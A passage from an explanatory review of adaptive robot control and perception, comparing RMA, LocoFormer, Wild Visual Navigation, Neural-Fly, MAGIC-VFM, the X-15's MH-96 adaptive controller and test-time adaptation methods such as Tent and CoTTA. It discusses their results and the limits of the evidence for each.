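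| RMA | Extrinsics estimated from the last half-second | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Robust policy | None, but trained over the randomised conditions | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| System identification | Estimates of the physical settings themselves | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| RMA without adaptation | No estimate from the module | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Offline optimisation | Extrinsics tuned on 40,000 steps of test experience | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

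Switching off the adaptation module lowers RMA's success rate by 21.4 percentage points, but this overstates the benefit of adaptation. The base policy learned to rely on z, so without the module it does worse than the robust policy, which never had that input. The robust policy is therefore a fairer comparison. RMA's success rate is 11.1 points higher than the robust policy's, and it travels about 19% farther. It closes roughly four fifths of the gap between the robust policy and the expert. With 3,000 episodes per method, chance differences between episodes cannot explain that gain, but three training runs give little information about how much the result varies between runs.

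System identification, which estimates properties such as friction and mass directly, scored 17 points lower than estimating the extrinsics. Different combinations of load and motor strength can be indistinguishable to the robot, and it doesn't need to tell them apart if they require the same steps.

These simulated conditions were only mildly out of distribution. Payloads ranged up to 6 kg in training and 7 kg in testing, and friction coefficients ranged from 0.05 to 4.5 in training and from 0.04 to 6.0 in testing. Most test conditions were within the training range, so the table mainly shows how well each method handles frequent changes among fairly familiar conditions.

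The real-world trials tested conditions further from the training data. Indoors, the A1 carried up to 12 kg, equal to its own weight and twice the training maximum, with what Kumar and colleagues call a high success rate. Without the adaptation module, it rarely fell under heavy loads but stopped moving forward above 8 kg. With the manufacturer's controller, performance began to degrade at 8 kg, and the robot sagged and eventually fell as the load grew. RMA succeeded in every trial on a memory-foam mattress and on uneven foam, and in 80% of trials when stepping down 15 cm.

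Most of these figures come from five trials. The 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is 57% to 100% for five successes out of five, and 38% to 96% for four out of five. Kumar and colleagues limited the baselines in the hardware trials to avoid damaging the robot, and they left out the robust policy, which is the most important comparison. Their best evidence that adaptation beats randomisation therefore comes from simulation.

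In one hardware test, the robot, with plastic wrapped around its feet, successfully crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In the run that Kumar and colleagues plotted, it began to slip after about two seconds, and two components of the estimated extrinsics jumped. The knee torque rose, the steps roughly regained their rhythm, and the estimate stayed at its new values while the surface remained slippery. This is fairly direct evidence that the module detected the slip, but not that the new estimate caused the recovery.

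RMA was the only controller tested outdoors, where it never failed on sand, mud or dirt, or in tall vegetation. It succeeded in 80% of trials across piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% of trials down the stairs of a hiking trail, although its training had included no stairs. Most failures came from sudden drops on the stairs and from rocks that caught several legs at once. RMA adapts using the last half second of the robot's history, which is too late in such cases because a robot without a camera can't detect a step until it has missed it.

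### Longer memories

Half a second of history may be enough to detect oil, but larger changes take longer to identify. LocoFormer, a transformer controller from the robotics company Skild AI, has a much longer memory. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained it on about 100,000 randomly generated two- and four-legged robots, some with wheels. It processes its history in segments, and each layer can use stored results from the previous segment. A six-layer model with 128-step segments can therefore draw on up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second.

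Its memory also carries over after a fall. During training, the robot could make several attempts in a row, and the reward covered all of them, so an early failure could increase the total reward if it provided information that improved later attempts. The weights stay fixed in use, so the robot learns from falls only through the stored history.

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten robots absent from its training, each on rough terrain in 1,000 randomised environments. With no further training on the new robots, it scored 0.96 for average progress towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Five seconds of practice raised this to 0.98. Transformers trained on each target robot scored 0.99. Another transformer, which received the robot's exact geometry but had a memory of only 64 steps, scored 0.78. This is good evidence that long memory helps, because the transformer with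 the shorter memory had better information about the robot's body.

A gated recurrent network trained in the same way averaged 0.37, with 0.74 on one wheeled robot but 0.09 on the G1 humanoid. The low humanoid score suggests the network may never have learned to control humanoids. If so, the comparison shows less about adaptation than the average implies.

In tests on real robots, Liu and colleagues locked a knee on a four-legged robot as it walked. It tipped forward, then learned to walk on three legs within two or three seconds. They also cut off a robot's lower legs, and it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before moving forward with large swings of its thighs. A robot set to walk on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. No success rates are given for these demonstrations, which test adaptation to new bodies more than to new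 ground. Deepak Pathak co-authored both RMA and its successor, LocoFormer, so LocoFormer is not an independent check on RMA.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) is more critical of RMA and similar methods. It argues that their encoders learn correlations between past motion and hidden conditions but don't learn to predict how the robot will move, so they react to severe disturbances instead of anticipating them. It proposes adapting the weights of a trained policy inside a learned model of the robot's dynamics, to fit the policy to one set of conditions that may lie outside its original training range.

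Learning such a model requires data from the robot in the new conditions. Kumar and colleagues had rejected adaptation that depends on this data, because even three to five minutes of walking on difficult ground might damage a robot that had not yet adapted to it.

*TTT-Parkour* (2026) avoids most of that risk by fine-tuning the policy in simulation before the robot attempts a real obstacle course. Operators scan and reconstruct the course in just over two minutes, then fine-tune the policy on the reconstruction for about eight more. The experiments covered 13 real courses, including stakes, wedges and narrow beams, with five trials on each. Fine-tuning on one course helped on another mainly when the two were similar, so a new course may need another ten minutes of scanning and fine-tuning.

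Both methods change the weights between outings, not while the robot is moving, so engineers could test the new policy in simulation and hold it back if the simulated robot fell too often.

### Learning what good ground looks like

To choose a route, a robot must judge from a distance how easily it can cross each patch of ground, a property called traversability. Older systems estimate traversability from the terrain's shape, using depth cameras or laser scanners. This fails badly in vegetation, because tall grass looks like a solid obstacle in an elevation map even if the robot could walk through it. Systems that assign terrain to fixed classes, such as gravel and grass, need labelled images and someone to decide which classes are passable.

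Wild Visual Navigation gets its training labels from the robot's own walking. In *Wild visual navigation*, Mattamala and Frey (2025) describe an extended version built around a loop that starts with a person driving the robot for a few minutes. A vision transformer, trained beforehand without human labels, converts each camera image into 384 numbers per pixel. Its weights stay frozen, as in some driving models. The system averages these numbers over about 100 regions of the image, and a small network with hidden layers of 256 and 32 units turns each region's numbers into a score between 0 (impassable) and 1 (fully passable). Only this network and a companion that shares its hidden layers learn in the field.

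The training signal is traction, which the system measures by comparing the velocity the robot should have with the one it achieves:

error = ½ × [(commanded forward speed − actual)² + (commanded sideways speed − actual)²]

After smoothing, a sigmoid function converts the error to a score:

score = σ(−k × (error − threshold))

Engineers set k and the threshold for each robot. Suppose they choose k = 40 and a threshold of 0.1, and the robot should walk forward at 1 metre per second. On firm grass it walks at 0.9 metres per second, so the error is 0.005 and the score is about 0.98. In deep mud it walks at 0.3 metres per second, so the error is 0.245 and the score is close to zero.

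The robot measures this score while standing on a patch of ground, but the system needs to link the score to how the patch looks from farther away. It therefore stores recent images and projects the robot's track back into them. A region of grass seen from several metres away gets the score the robot measured when it got there.

Most of each image shows places the robot never visited. Treating them all as impassable would make it far too timid, so the system asks how unfamiliar they look. The companion network learns to compress and reconstruct the features of ground that the robot has crossed. It reconstructs familiar ground well and strange things, such as tree trunks, badly. The system converts the reconstruction error L to a confidence c that the region resembles crossed ground. If L is at or below the average for crossed ground, c is 1. Above the average it falls off as

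c = exp(−(L − μ)² / (2 × (2σ)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of L on crossed ground. The small network then minimises

(score − measured traction)² over crossed regions + (1 − c) × score² over the others

An unvisited region whose error is two standard deviations above the mean has c = 0.61, so the training term that pushes the network to rate it impassable has a weight of 0.39. At six standard deviations, the weight is 0.99. For a region that looks just like the path, the weight is near zero, and the network can give it the same score as the path.

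All of this ran on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin computer carried by an ANYmal, a four-legged robot much larger than the A1. One process computed scores from the camera images while another kept training the model, and the first loaded the latest weights every five seconds. Wild Visual Navigation changed where the robot went but not its gait, which a separate learned controller handled.

### Two minutes in the woods

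In an Oxford park, the network's passability scores were very poor after 21 seconds of learning. After two minutes and about 800 training steps, it marked the dirt as passable and a tree as impassable. In woodland near Oxford, its map showed tall grass as passable, while two shape-based methods had marked it as impassable. Indoors in Tübingen, the network correctly marked windows and closed glass doors as impassable, while the shape-based map had shown them as passable.

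A person was at the controls in those tests. In a closed-loop test, an operator drove the robot through another patch of woodland for two minutes, then gave it eight goals deliberately placed behind trees. The robot reached all eight, using only the learned scores to plan its path. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 68%.

For the longest runs, Mattamala and Frey trained the network on a park footpath for less than two minutes, then switched learning off so that the robot would keep the demonstrated preference for the path. The robot followed the path for 0.55, 0.5 and 1.4 kilometres in three runs, with an operator correcting its heading at some junctions. In the 0.5-kilometre run, which used looser settings, the robot headed for patches of mud that looked like the path, and the operator had to intervene.

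The field results show that a robot can learn a new place quickly. They provide little evidence about continuing to learn without supervision, since the kilometre-scale runs used frozen weights. They also do not measure robustness to a shift in the usual sense, because the network started from random weights and had no earlier training conditions to depart from. Its general knowledge of the world came from the frozen vision transformer. The field tests compare the network with shape-based methods, but not with a fixed visual network trained in advance on many kinds of terrain, which would be the natural equivalent of the robust policy in walking.

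Later work comes closer to testing relearning directly against fixed general knowledge. COTRATE, the method presented in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026), keeps learning as the robot moves through different off-road settings. In three environments and on two kinds of robot, it found routes that took less effort than those found by existing self-supervised systems and by open-vocabulary models, which recognise terrain from text descriptions. Lower effort does not guarantee safety, however, since a robot could save effort on most routes and still drive into a ditch on one.

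*FLINT* (2026) takes a simpler approach, attaching a small trained network to frozen visual features. It runs on an ordinary processor with one camera, without a graphics processor or laser scanner. Its experiments compare hand-drawn training labels with labels generated from a driven track in three different ways, and test the resulting models zero-shot, in replay and live in the field. If such a model works well enough on new terrain, many robots will not need to learn as they move.

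Dense vegetation is harder because the robot may be able to push an apparent obstacle aside. *Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation through Interaction for Unstructured, Densely Vegetated Environments* (2025) updates a three-dimensional map of voxels (small cells) as the robot interacts with the plants. Touch can reveal things hidden from a camera, such as a rock in a bush, but only at the moment of contact.

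### Ground that gives no second lesson

Learning from traction is risky because the robot collects labels only on terrain it has survived. A ravine or a deep bog never enters the training data with the correct label, because the first robot to measure it is lost.

Wild Visual Navigation fills this gap by assuming that unvisited ground is impassable unless it looks like ground the robot has crossed. This works for a river in a park where the robot has only walked on grass, but it doesn't protect the robot from dangerous ground that looks like safe ground. If a bog is covered with the same grass as the meadow beside it, the companion network reconstructs it easily, c is close to 1, the penalty almost vanishes, and the bog gets the meadow's high score. The same error occurred with the muddy patches in the Oxford park, where it was harmless.

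The unfamiliarity check can also fail when the ground does look different. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that networks of this kind sometimes generalise too well and accurately reconstruct things that were not in their training data. The reconstruction error then stays small, and the system rates impassable terrain as easy to cross. A robot dog at walking pace may fall as a result, while an off-road vehicle at speed has less time to correct the mistake.

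Traction is a poor measure of danger. A robot can have good traction on a rotten footbridge that is about to break, or on a ledge beside a drop. Mattamala and Frey list the traction score among their system's main limitations.

Even hundreds of safe crossings leave room for a serious risk of sinking. If a robot crosses 300 patches of similar-looking mud without sinking, the 95% upper limit on its chance of sinking in the next one is still about 1% (3 divided by the number of safe crossings). A robot that crosses 100 such patches a day could therefore sink about once a day. The limit assumes that the 300 patches were a fair sample, which they won't be if a careful operator chose them.

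The opposite mistake also tends to persist. A robot that wrongly avoids tall grass never steps on it, so it never collects the label that would correct the mistake. *Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation*, in its review of earlier work, describes a robot that learned to prefer a gravel path to the grass beside it. This preference is sensible in a park but less useful when the only way to an injured person is through grass. A short human demonstration can correct it if someone is available to give one.

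Simulation can supply the failures missing from a robot's real-world experience. In RMA's training, an episode ended whenever the simulated robot's body dropped below 28 cm or tilted too far, and the policy could learn from any number of these falls. *TTT-Parkour* also uses simulated failures, but trains on a scan of one particular obstacle before the robot touches it. This only prepares the robot for dangers that the simulator includes. A scan records the shape of a narrow beam but not whether the wood is rotten, so a robot trained on it can learn to balance on a beam that will not hold it.

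Robots could also share labels, so that a whole fleet learns from one surviving robot's experience. But traversability depends on the robot as well as the ground. *FLINT* gives the example of a robot heavy enough to crush brush, which labels the brush as passable. A smaller robot that uses this label unchanged will drive into brush it cannot get through.

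## Flight and vehicle controllers that adapt with a stability guarantee

A robot that relearns which ground is passable has no guarantee that its scores will improve. Following a given path is a narrower task, and engineers can sometimes prove that a controller will keep the error within limits while it adapts. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on drone flights in six steady winds, then let the drone adjust only 12 weights in the network's last layer during flight. This is weight adaptation, whereas RMA keeps its weights fixed and estimates the conditions underfoot.

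### One network for several winds

A drone's motion follows Newton's law, with one term that is hard to model:

mass × acceleration = gravity + rotor thrust + f

Here f is the force that a simple model of the drone leaves out, mostly from wind and drag. Neural-Fly approximates it as

f ≈ φ(x) × a

The input x holds 11 numbers: three for velocity, four for the drone's orientation and four for the commands to its rotors. The network φ turns these into four outputs, called basis functions. The coefficients a set how much of each basis function to add, with four coefficients for each of the three directions of force. The network is meant to capture how the force depends on the drone's own motion, a relationship that is similar in every wind, and the coefficients are meant to capture the wind.

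O'Connell and colleagues prove that this split can approximate any sufficiently smooth force as closely as desired, given enough basis functions. Neural-Fly uses only four, so experiments are needed to show whether that is enough.

The training data came from flying the drone along random paths for two minutes in each of six wind speeds, from still air to 6.1 metres per second. Each training step took two batches of data from the same wind, found the coefficients that best fitted the first batch, then adjusted φ so that the same coefficients would also predict the second. This mimics flight, where the drone has to work out a few coefficients quickly and then rely on them.

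A drone leans into the wind, so its tilt in this data indicates the wind speed. The network φ could therefore memorise a separate force pattern for each tilt and leave the coefficients the same in every wind. If the drone later took up a calm-weather tilt in a strong wind, φ would supply the calm-weather pattern. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to predict the wind condition from φ's output, and trained φ to make that prediction fail. Information about the wind then had to go into the coefficients.

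### How the coefficients change in flight

Fifty times a second, the controller computes the force it wants from the rotors:

u = force required by the known model − K s − φ(x) â

Here â is the current estimate of the coefficients, so the last term cancels the predicted wind force. The tracking error s is the velocity error plus Λ times the position error. The fixed gains K and Λ set how strongly the controller corrects these errors.

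The coefficients change at the rate

dâ/dt = −λâ − P φᵀ R⁻¹ (φâ − y) + P φᵀ s

The first term slowly pulls the coefficients towards zero. Without it, a coefficient that has no effect on the current manoeuvre could drift. Many older adaptive controllers avoided this drift only if the flight path was varied enough that every coefficient kept affecting the motion.

The second term corrects prediction errors. The drone infers the missing force, y, from its measured acceleration and compares it with the prediction φâ. R represents the noise in that measurement, so a larger R gives a smaller correction. The third term responds to tracking errors: if the drone is drifting downwind of its path, the wind force is probably larger than the estimate. P sets the size of both corrections. The controller continually recomputes P so that uncertain coefficients change faster. This works much like a Kalman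 filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

In a toy case with one coefficient, φ = 2 and â = 1.5, so the predicted force is 3 newtons, while the measured force is 4. With P = 0.1, R = 1, λ = 0.01 and s = 0.3, the three terms are −0.015, +0.2 and +0.06, so â rises at 0.245 per second. After half a second at that rate, the predicted force would be about 3.2 newtons.

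### What the proof covers

The proof follows a single number that measures the total error. With one coefficient and motion in one direction, it is

V = mass × s² + (error in â)² / P

V is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that acts like stored energy. Wrong coefficients disturb the drone's motion, which adds −2 × s × φ × (error in â) to the rate of change of V. The third term of the update law adds the same amount with a plus sign, so the two cancel. The remaining terms make V fall whenever it is large compared with the disturbances. O'Connell and colleagues warn that attaching an estimator to a controller without the third term can make the whole system unstable.

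The theorem states that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

the largest value over time of C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖)

where d is the part of the force that φ cannot express with any choice of coefficients, ε is the measurement noise, and da/dt is how fast the ideal coefficients change as the wind changes. The term λ‖a‖ is the price of pulling the coefficients towards zero. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that depend on the drone, the gains and the network.

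The error therefore ends up within a bound but may not reach zero. Suppose an unexplained sideways force of 0.5 newtons remains, K is 10 newtons per metre per second, and Λ is 1 per second. Then s settles at 0.05 metres per second and the drone flies 5 centimetres off its path. Doubling the unexplained force would double that distance.

The theorem assumes that the desired path has no sudden jumps, that the equation of motion holds and that the noise is bounded. It also assumes that the drone produces the force the controller commands. In practice, a standard autopilot must first tilt the drone, which takes time, and the rotors have a maximum thrust. O'Connell and colleagues say that flight near those limits needs further research.

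The proof also assumes that time is continuous, while the drone's computer runs in discrete steps. In development, a simple step-by-step version of the equations sometimes gave values of P that the proof rules out, so the researchers replaced it with a more careful version.

The important term in unfamiliar conditions is d, the network's misfit. The bound grows in proportion to d, but nobody knows how large d will be in a wind that nobody has flown in. O'Connell and colleagues point out that the theorem holds even for a network that outputs only zeros, because ordinary feedback then controls the vehicle. The guarantee is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about wind.

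The theorem also does not address whether the path is safe or the position estimate is correct. A drone could satisfy it by tracking a path to within 3 centimetres, even if that path led into a wall. A safety case could use the theorem as evidence for tracking, but would need other evidence for obstacle avoidance and perception.

Newer adaptive controllers, such as the recurrent driving controllers of Lemmel and colleagues, update more than the last layer. Weights inside a recurrent network affect its output nonlinearly, so the cancellation in Neural-Fly's proof does not apply to them without modification.

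### Winds beyond the training range

O'Connell and colleagues tested Neural-Fly in a wind tunnel with 1,296 fans. The drone, 85 centimetres wide and 2.6 kilograms in weight, flew a figure of eight that took 6.28 seconds per lap. They compared it with three established controllers:

- A nonlinear controller with fixed gains corrects for wind only by slowly accumulating past position errors.
- Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) estimates the missing force directly from recent measurements.
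- L1 adaptive control also estimates the force directly, with a different update rule.

They also flew two variants of their own method. "Constant" keeps the update law but replaces the network with a constant, and "Transfer" uses a network trained on a smaller drone with a different design. The table gives the mean distance from the path in centimetres. The last three columns cover winds beyond the training range.

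| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-gain nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly, Constant | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, Transfer | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

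Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including one twice as fast as any in its training data. Its error averaged 35% lower than INDI's, with the gap ranging from 54% in still air to 14% at 12.1 metres per second. Between those two conditions, Neural-Fly's error tripled while INDI's grew by 60%. This fits the theorem, since a network trained in lighter winds should fit less well in stronger ones. O'Connell and colleagues did find larger mismatches between predicted and measured force in stronger winds.

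Each figure is an average over six laps, about 38 seconds of flight, so the 1.4-centimetre gap at the highest speed is weaker evidence than the large gaps elsewhere.

Classical adaptation was no sure help either. In the strongest wind, the L1 controller was barely better than the one with fixed gains.

The network helps by removing a delay. INDI, L1 and the Constant variant all respond only after the force has changed and been measured. Tuning them to respond faster shortens the lag but amplifies sensor noise. Once Neural-Fly has found coefficients for the current wind, φ predicts how the force will change as the drone turns, with little further adjustment. In a steady hover the force hardly changes, and even a controller that slowly accumulates past errors would eventually cancel it. The network's advantage therefore lies in fast manoeuvres, such as the figure of eight used in the tests.

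The drone also flew through gates 110 centimetres wide, with a minimum clearance of about 10 centimetres. The wind in those flights never exceeded 4.9 metres per second, well within the training range. At 12.1 metres per second, a mean error of 8.7 centimetres would have used up nearly all of that clearance.

Neural-Fly's mean error outdoors was 7.5 centimetres in a breeze of up to 17 kilometres per hour (about 4.7 metres per second), roughly double its indoor error in a similar wind. The drone relied on satellite positioning outdoors, which made its estimates of position and wind force less precise. O'Connell and colleagues report no outdoor results for other controllers, so the test shows that Neural-Fly works outside the laboratory but not that it outperforms the alternatives there.

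### Slipping tracks and visual features

A ground vehicle on a loose slope loses a share of whatever speed it commands. If its tracks turn fast enough for 1 metre per second and it moves at 0.8, it has to command 1.25 to get the speed it wants. Lupu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *MAGIC-VFM*, therefore changed the model so that the disturbance multiplies the command u:

disturbance ≈ (θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + θ₃Φ₃ + θ₄Φ₄) × u

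Each Φ is a small matrix that a network computes from the vehicle's velocity and visual features of the ground. A frozen vision transformer with 21 million parameters extracts these features from camera images. During the drive, only the four coefficients θ change, under an update law with the same three terms as Neural-Fly's. MAGIC-VFM extends Neural-Fly and shares a co-author with it, Soon-Jo Chung of Caltech, so it is not an independent check on the earlier work.

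The controller uses camera images to predict slip as soon as the ground looks loose, and it adjusts the coefficients to correct the prediction when the ground's appearance is misleading. Lupu and colleagues simulated surfaces that looked alike but had different amounts of slip, as deep and shallow sand can. The coefficients had to change more than on familiar ground, but the error stayed below that of an adaptive controller without visual features. A bog covered in meadow grass presents the same ambiguity, but this controller only compensates for slip once the vehicle is on the surface and does not decide whether to go there.

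Like Neural-Fly's, the stability result gives a bounded region whose size depends on misfit, noise and the speed of change. The controller in effect divides by its estimate of how well the tracks work, so the command grows without limit as that estimate approaches zero, which is roughly what happens when a vehicle is stuck in sand. For a car-like vehicle, the proof also requires forward motion and a heading error below 90 degrees, so it does not apply to a car that has spun round.

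The main hardware test was on two slopes at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one of flagstones and one of loose gravel. Over five runs each, the adaptive controller without visual features strayed 13.0 centimetres from a straight path (root mean square), and MAGIC-VFM strayed 6.1 centimetres, or 53% less. The two did about equally well on the flagstones but differed on the gravel. However, Lupu and colleagues had collected the training data by driving for 20 minutes on those same slopes. MAGIC-VFM also started with coefficients from training, while the other controller started from zero. The result shows that visual features help on known ground but is only weak evidence that they help on new ground.

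In an indoor test that departed further from the training conditions, Lupu and colleagues repeatedly cut the speed of the right track by 70%, with no signal to the controller, on a floor absent from the training data. A controller without adaptation strayed 10.2 centimetres from a figure-of-eight path. Adaptation alone reduced the error to 7.9 centimetres, and adding visual features reduced it to 7.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from adaptation, as one would expect for a fault that a camera cannot detect.

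A version without visual features also ran in 2023 trials for DARPA, the US defence research agency, with a person steering by joystick. On a narrow course with artificial track faults, the error in forward speed was 42% lower with the new software, but the vehicle also drove about 2.5 times more slowly. Lupu and colleagues measured the error against the planner's commands in runs with the software and against the joystick in runs without it. The 42% therefore reflects the whole software package, and the share due to adaptation is unknown.

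### The self-adjusting gains of the X-15

Adaptive flight control is much older than these networks. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Two of the three X-15s had control systems with fixed gains, and the third had the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell. The third X-15 broke up in flight on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. A later NASA review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describes this as the only fatal aerospace flight accident on a craft with adaptive flight control.

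The MH-96 estimated nothing about the air or the aircraft. It compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the desired rate, multiplied the difference by a gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly. A higher gain gives a sharper response until the aircraft starts to oscillate, and the highest safe gain varies greatly between thin and thick air. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the rule that adjusted it:

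y = |controller output near 0.5 cycles per second| − threshold

When y was positive, the controller treated the movement as a sign of instability and lowered the gain, and when y was negative, it raised the gain. By design, this kept the gain close to the edge of instability. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as or better than the other two, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

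On the fatal flight, an electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet (26 kilometres) slightly degraded the controls. Adams switched to backup systems and then began a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, which went too far. The aircraft's heading began to drift, and by its peak altitude of 266,000 feet it pointed 15 degrees to the right of its path. The drift resumed on the way down, and the X-15 entered a spin at five times the speed of sound.

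Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was left upside down in a steep dive. NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* credits the recovery to some combination of his technique and the aircraft's natural stability. As the air thickened, the adaptive system set off an oscillation in pitch. According to Dydek and colleagues, this was a self-sustaining oscillation, or limit cycle, and it prevented any further attempt at recovery. The rule should have lowered the gain at the first sign of oscillation, but the oscillation persisted. Vertical loads reached 15 g, and the aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet.

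The self-adjusting gains thus clearly contributed to the last stage of the accident, but their part in the earlier loss of control is less certain. Dydek and colleagues simulated one explanation, in which the electrical disturbance made the right-hand control surface on the wing 80% less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted to about 15 degrees, left its path near the peak and spun, and its gains went into a limit cycle. In their account, the fault changed the aircraft so much that no gain the MH-96 could choose was adequate.

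This shows that such a fault could have caused much of what happened, but not that it did. The researchers had no flight recordings from the accident and chose the 80% figure themselves. An automatic controller replaced the pilot, so the simulation could not include confusion or a misread instrument. The wing-rocking stayed within normal limits and the simulated aircraft never came out of its spin, so the simulation cannot show whether Adams could have survived the dive with different gains.

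Other causes clearly mattered. The accident board found that the cockpit instruments had worked properly and attributed the loss of control to several causes, including distraction. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* adds that Adams may have played down his vertigo. The board's recommendations included a heading display in the control room and medical screening of future X-15 pilots for vertigo. The third X-15 was also the only one with advanced pilot displays, as *The X-15 3-65 Accident* notes, so comparing it with the other two aircraft cannot isolate the effect of adaptive control.

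Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". This describes the final dive fairly but leaves out the electrical fault and the spin that came before it.

Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern replacement controller. It allows for a loss of control effectiveness, much as MAGIC-VFM allows for a slowed track, and it adapts only to error not caused by control surfaces reaching their limits. In the simulated failure, the aircraft recovered and completed the flight with this controller. They conclude that all 200 flights would have ended safely with such a controller, but one assumed fault and a simulated pilot are far too little evidence for that claim.

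Their attention to control limits is still worth copying, because Neural-Fly's theorem does not account for those limits. The Neural-Fly drone can produce thrust of up to 2.2 times its own weight. If a gust and a sharp turn together require more, the rotors cannot deliver the force the proof assumes.

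## Car cameras that adapt to fog, rain, snow and night

Unlike flight controllers, camera networks get no quick measurement of their mistakes, so test-time adaptation relies on substitutes for correct labels, such as the network's own confidence. The better methods now add several percentage points of accuracy in real fog, rain and snow, but fewer at night. On ordinary drives, where most images look familiar, many methods have done worse than the same network without adaptation.

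### Fresh averages and lower entropy

The simplest method replaces the means and standard deviations stored in batch-normalisation layers with ones computed from the current images. Suppose one channel of a network had a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20 in training, and fog changes these to 0.30 and 0.10. A pixel with the value 0.40 is now above average, but the stored statistics normalise it to (0.40 − 0.50) / 0.20 = −0.5, as if it were below average. The current statistics give (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.10 = +1. The method only works if the current images are a representative sample of the conditions.

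Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in *Tent* (2020), recomputes these averages and also adjusts the scales and biases of the same layers. It lowers the entropy of the network's predictions:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each class and the sum runs over all classes. Take a patch of snow-covered pavement that a network rates as 70% road and 30% pavement. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61. If an update moves the prediction to 95% road and 5% pavement, the entropy falls to 0.20. The loss has dropped by two thirds, and the car is now almost certain that the pavement is road.

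The correct answer, 95% pavement, would also have an entropy of 0.20. But to get there, the prediction would have to pass through 50–50, where entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69. Gradient descent moves toward lower entropy, so for a single prediction it raises the probability of whichever class is already more likely.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on batches to prevent it. All images in a batch share the same scales and biases, so the network cannot push each prediction to certainty separately. If most predictions are right, a change that makes them more confident may also correct some of the wrong ones. Tent had an error rate of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the averages alone and 47.4% for the best fixed model trained for robustness.

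The approach can fail when most predictions start out wrong. Wang and colleagues took a network trained on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### A teacher that changes slowly

A mistake that Tent reinforces becomes part of the network that makes the next prediction. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) tried to slow this down with a method called CoTTA, which keeps two copies of the network. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions, and the teacher follows the student slowly:

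new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

With α = 0.999, a common choice, each update moves the teacher's weights 0.1% of the way towards the student's, so ten misleading images in a row move them only about 1% of the way. When the original network has low confidence in an image, the teacher averages its predictions over several rescaled and flipped copies of it.

CoTTA changes all the weights, so it needs protection against drift. After each update, it resets a random 1% of the student's weights to their values before deployment, so each weight returns to its original value about once every 100 updates.

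Even so, the student still learns any mistake that the teacher makes on every altered copy of an image.

### What the weather tests can show

The Adverse Conditions Dataset (ACDC) contains 4,006 real street images taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. Its labels use the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, a standard collection of clear daytime street scenes. In the protocol introduced with CoTTA, a network trained on Cityscapes processes 400 unlabelled images of each condition in a fixed order, then repeats the sequence.

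This test shows whether adaptation helps in real weather, but it has only 1,600 images, and from the second round on the network has already adapted to every image. Later rounds are therefore a better test of whether adaptation gradually damages the network than of how the network would handle new weather.

SHIFT comes from a driving simulator in which day can turn gradually into night, or a clear sky into fog. Researchers can change the weather while controlling other conditions and generate far longer sequences than ACDC offers. The images are computer graphics, so good results may not carry over to a real camera.

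Artificial corruptions take even less work to produce. Every damaged image has a clean original, so any loss of accuracy must come from the damage. But adding fog to a photograph of a dry street doesn't add the wet tarmac, headlight glare or changes in driving that can come with real fog. Corruption tests also tend to present long runs of equally damaged images, often in shuffled order, which makes the new averages easy to estimate. Estimating them is harder on the road, where a car waiting at a red light records nearly the same image repeatedly.

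All these tests are open-loop and measure only perception, so planning errors need separate tests.

### Results on ACDC since 2022

Wang and colleagues reported the first results, using SegFormer-B5, a transformer that assigns a class to every pixel. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area where prediction and label agree divided by the area that either one covers, averaged over classes. Without adaptation, the network scored 56.7%. CoTTA raised this modestly, to 58.6% over ten rounds, while recomputing the batch-normalisation averages lowered it to 52.0% and Tent lowered it to 52.3%. SegFormer has only one batch-normalisation layer, which partly explains why methods designed for such layers did badly.

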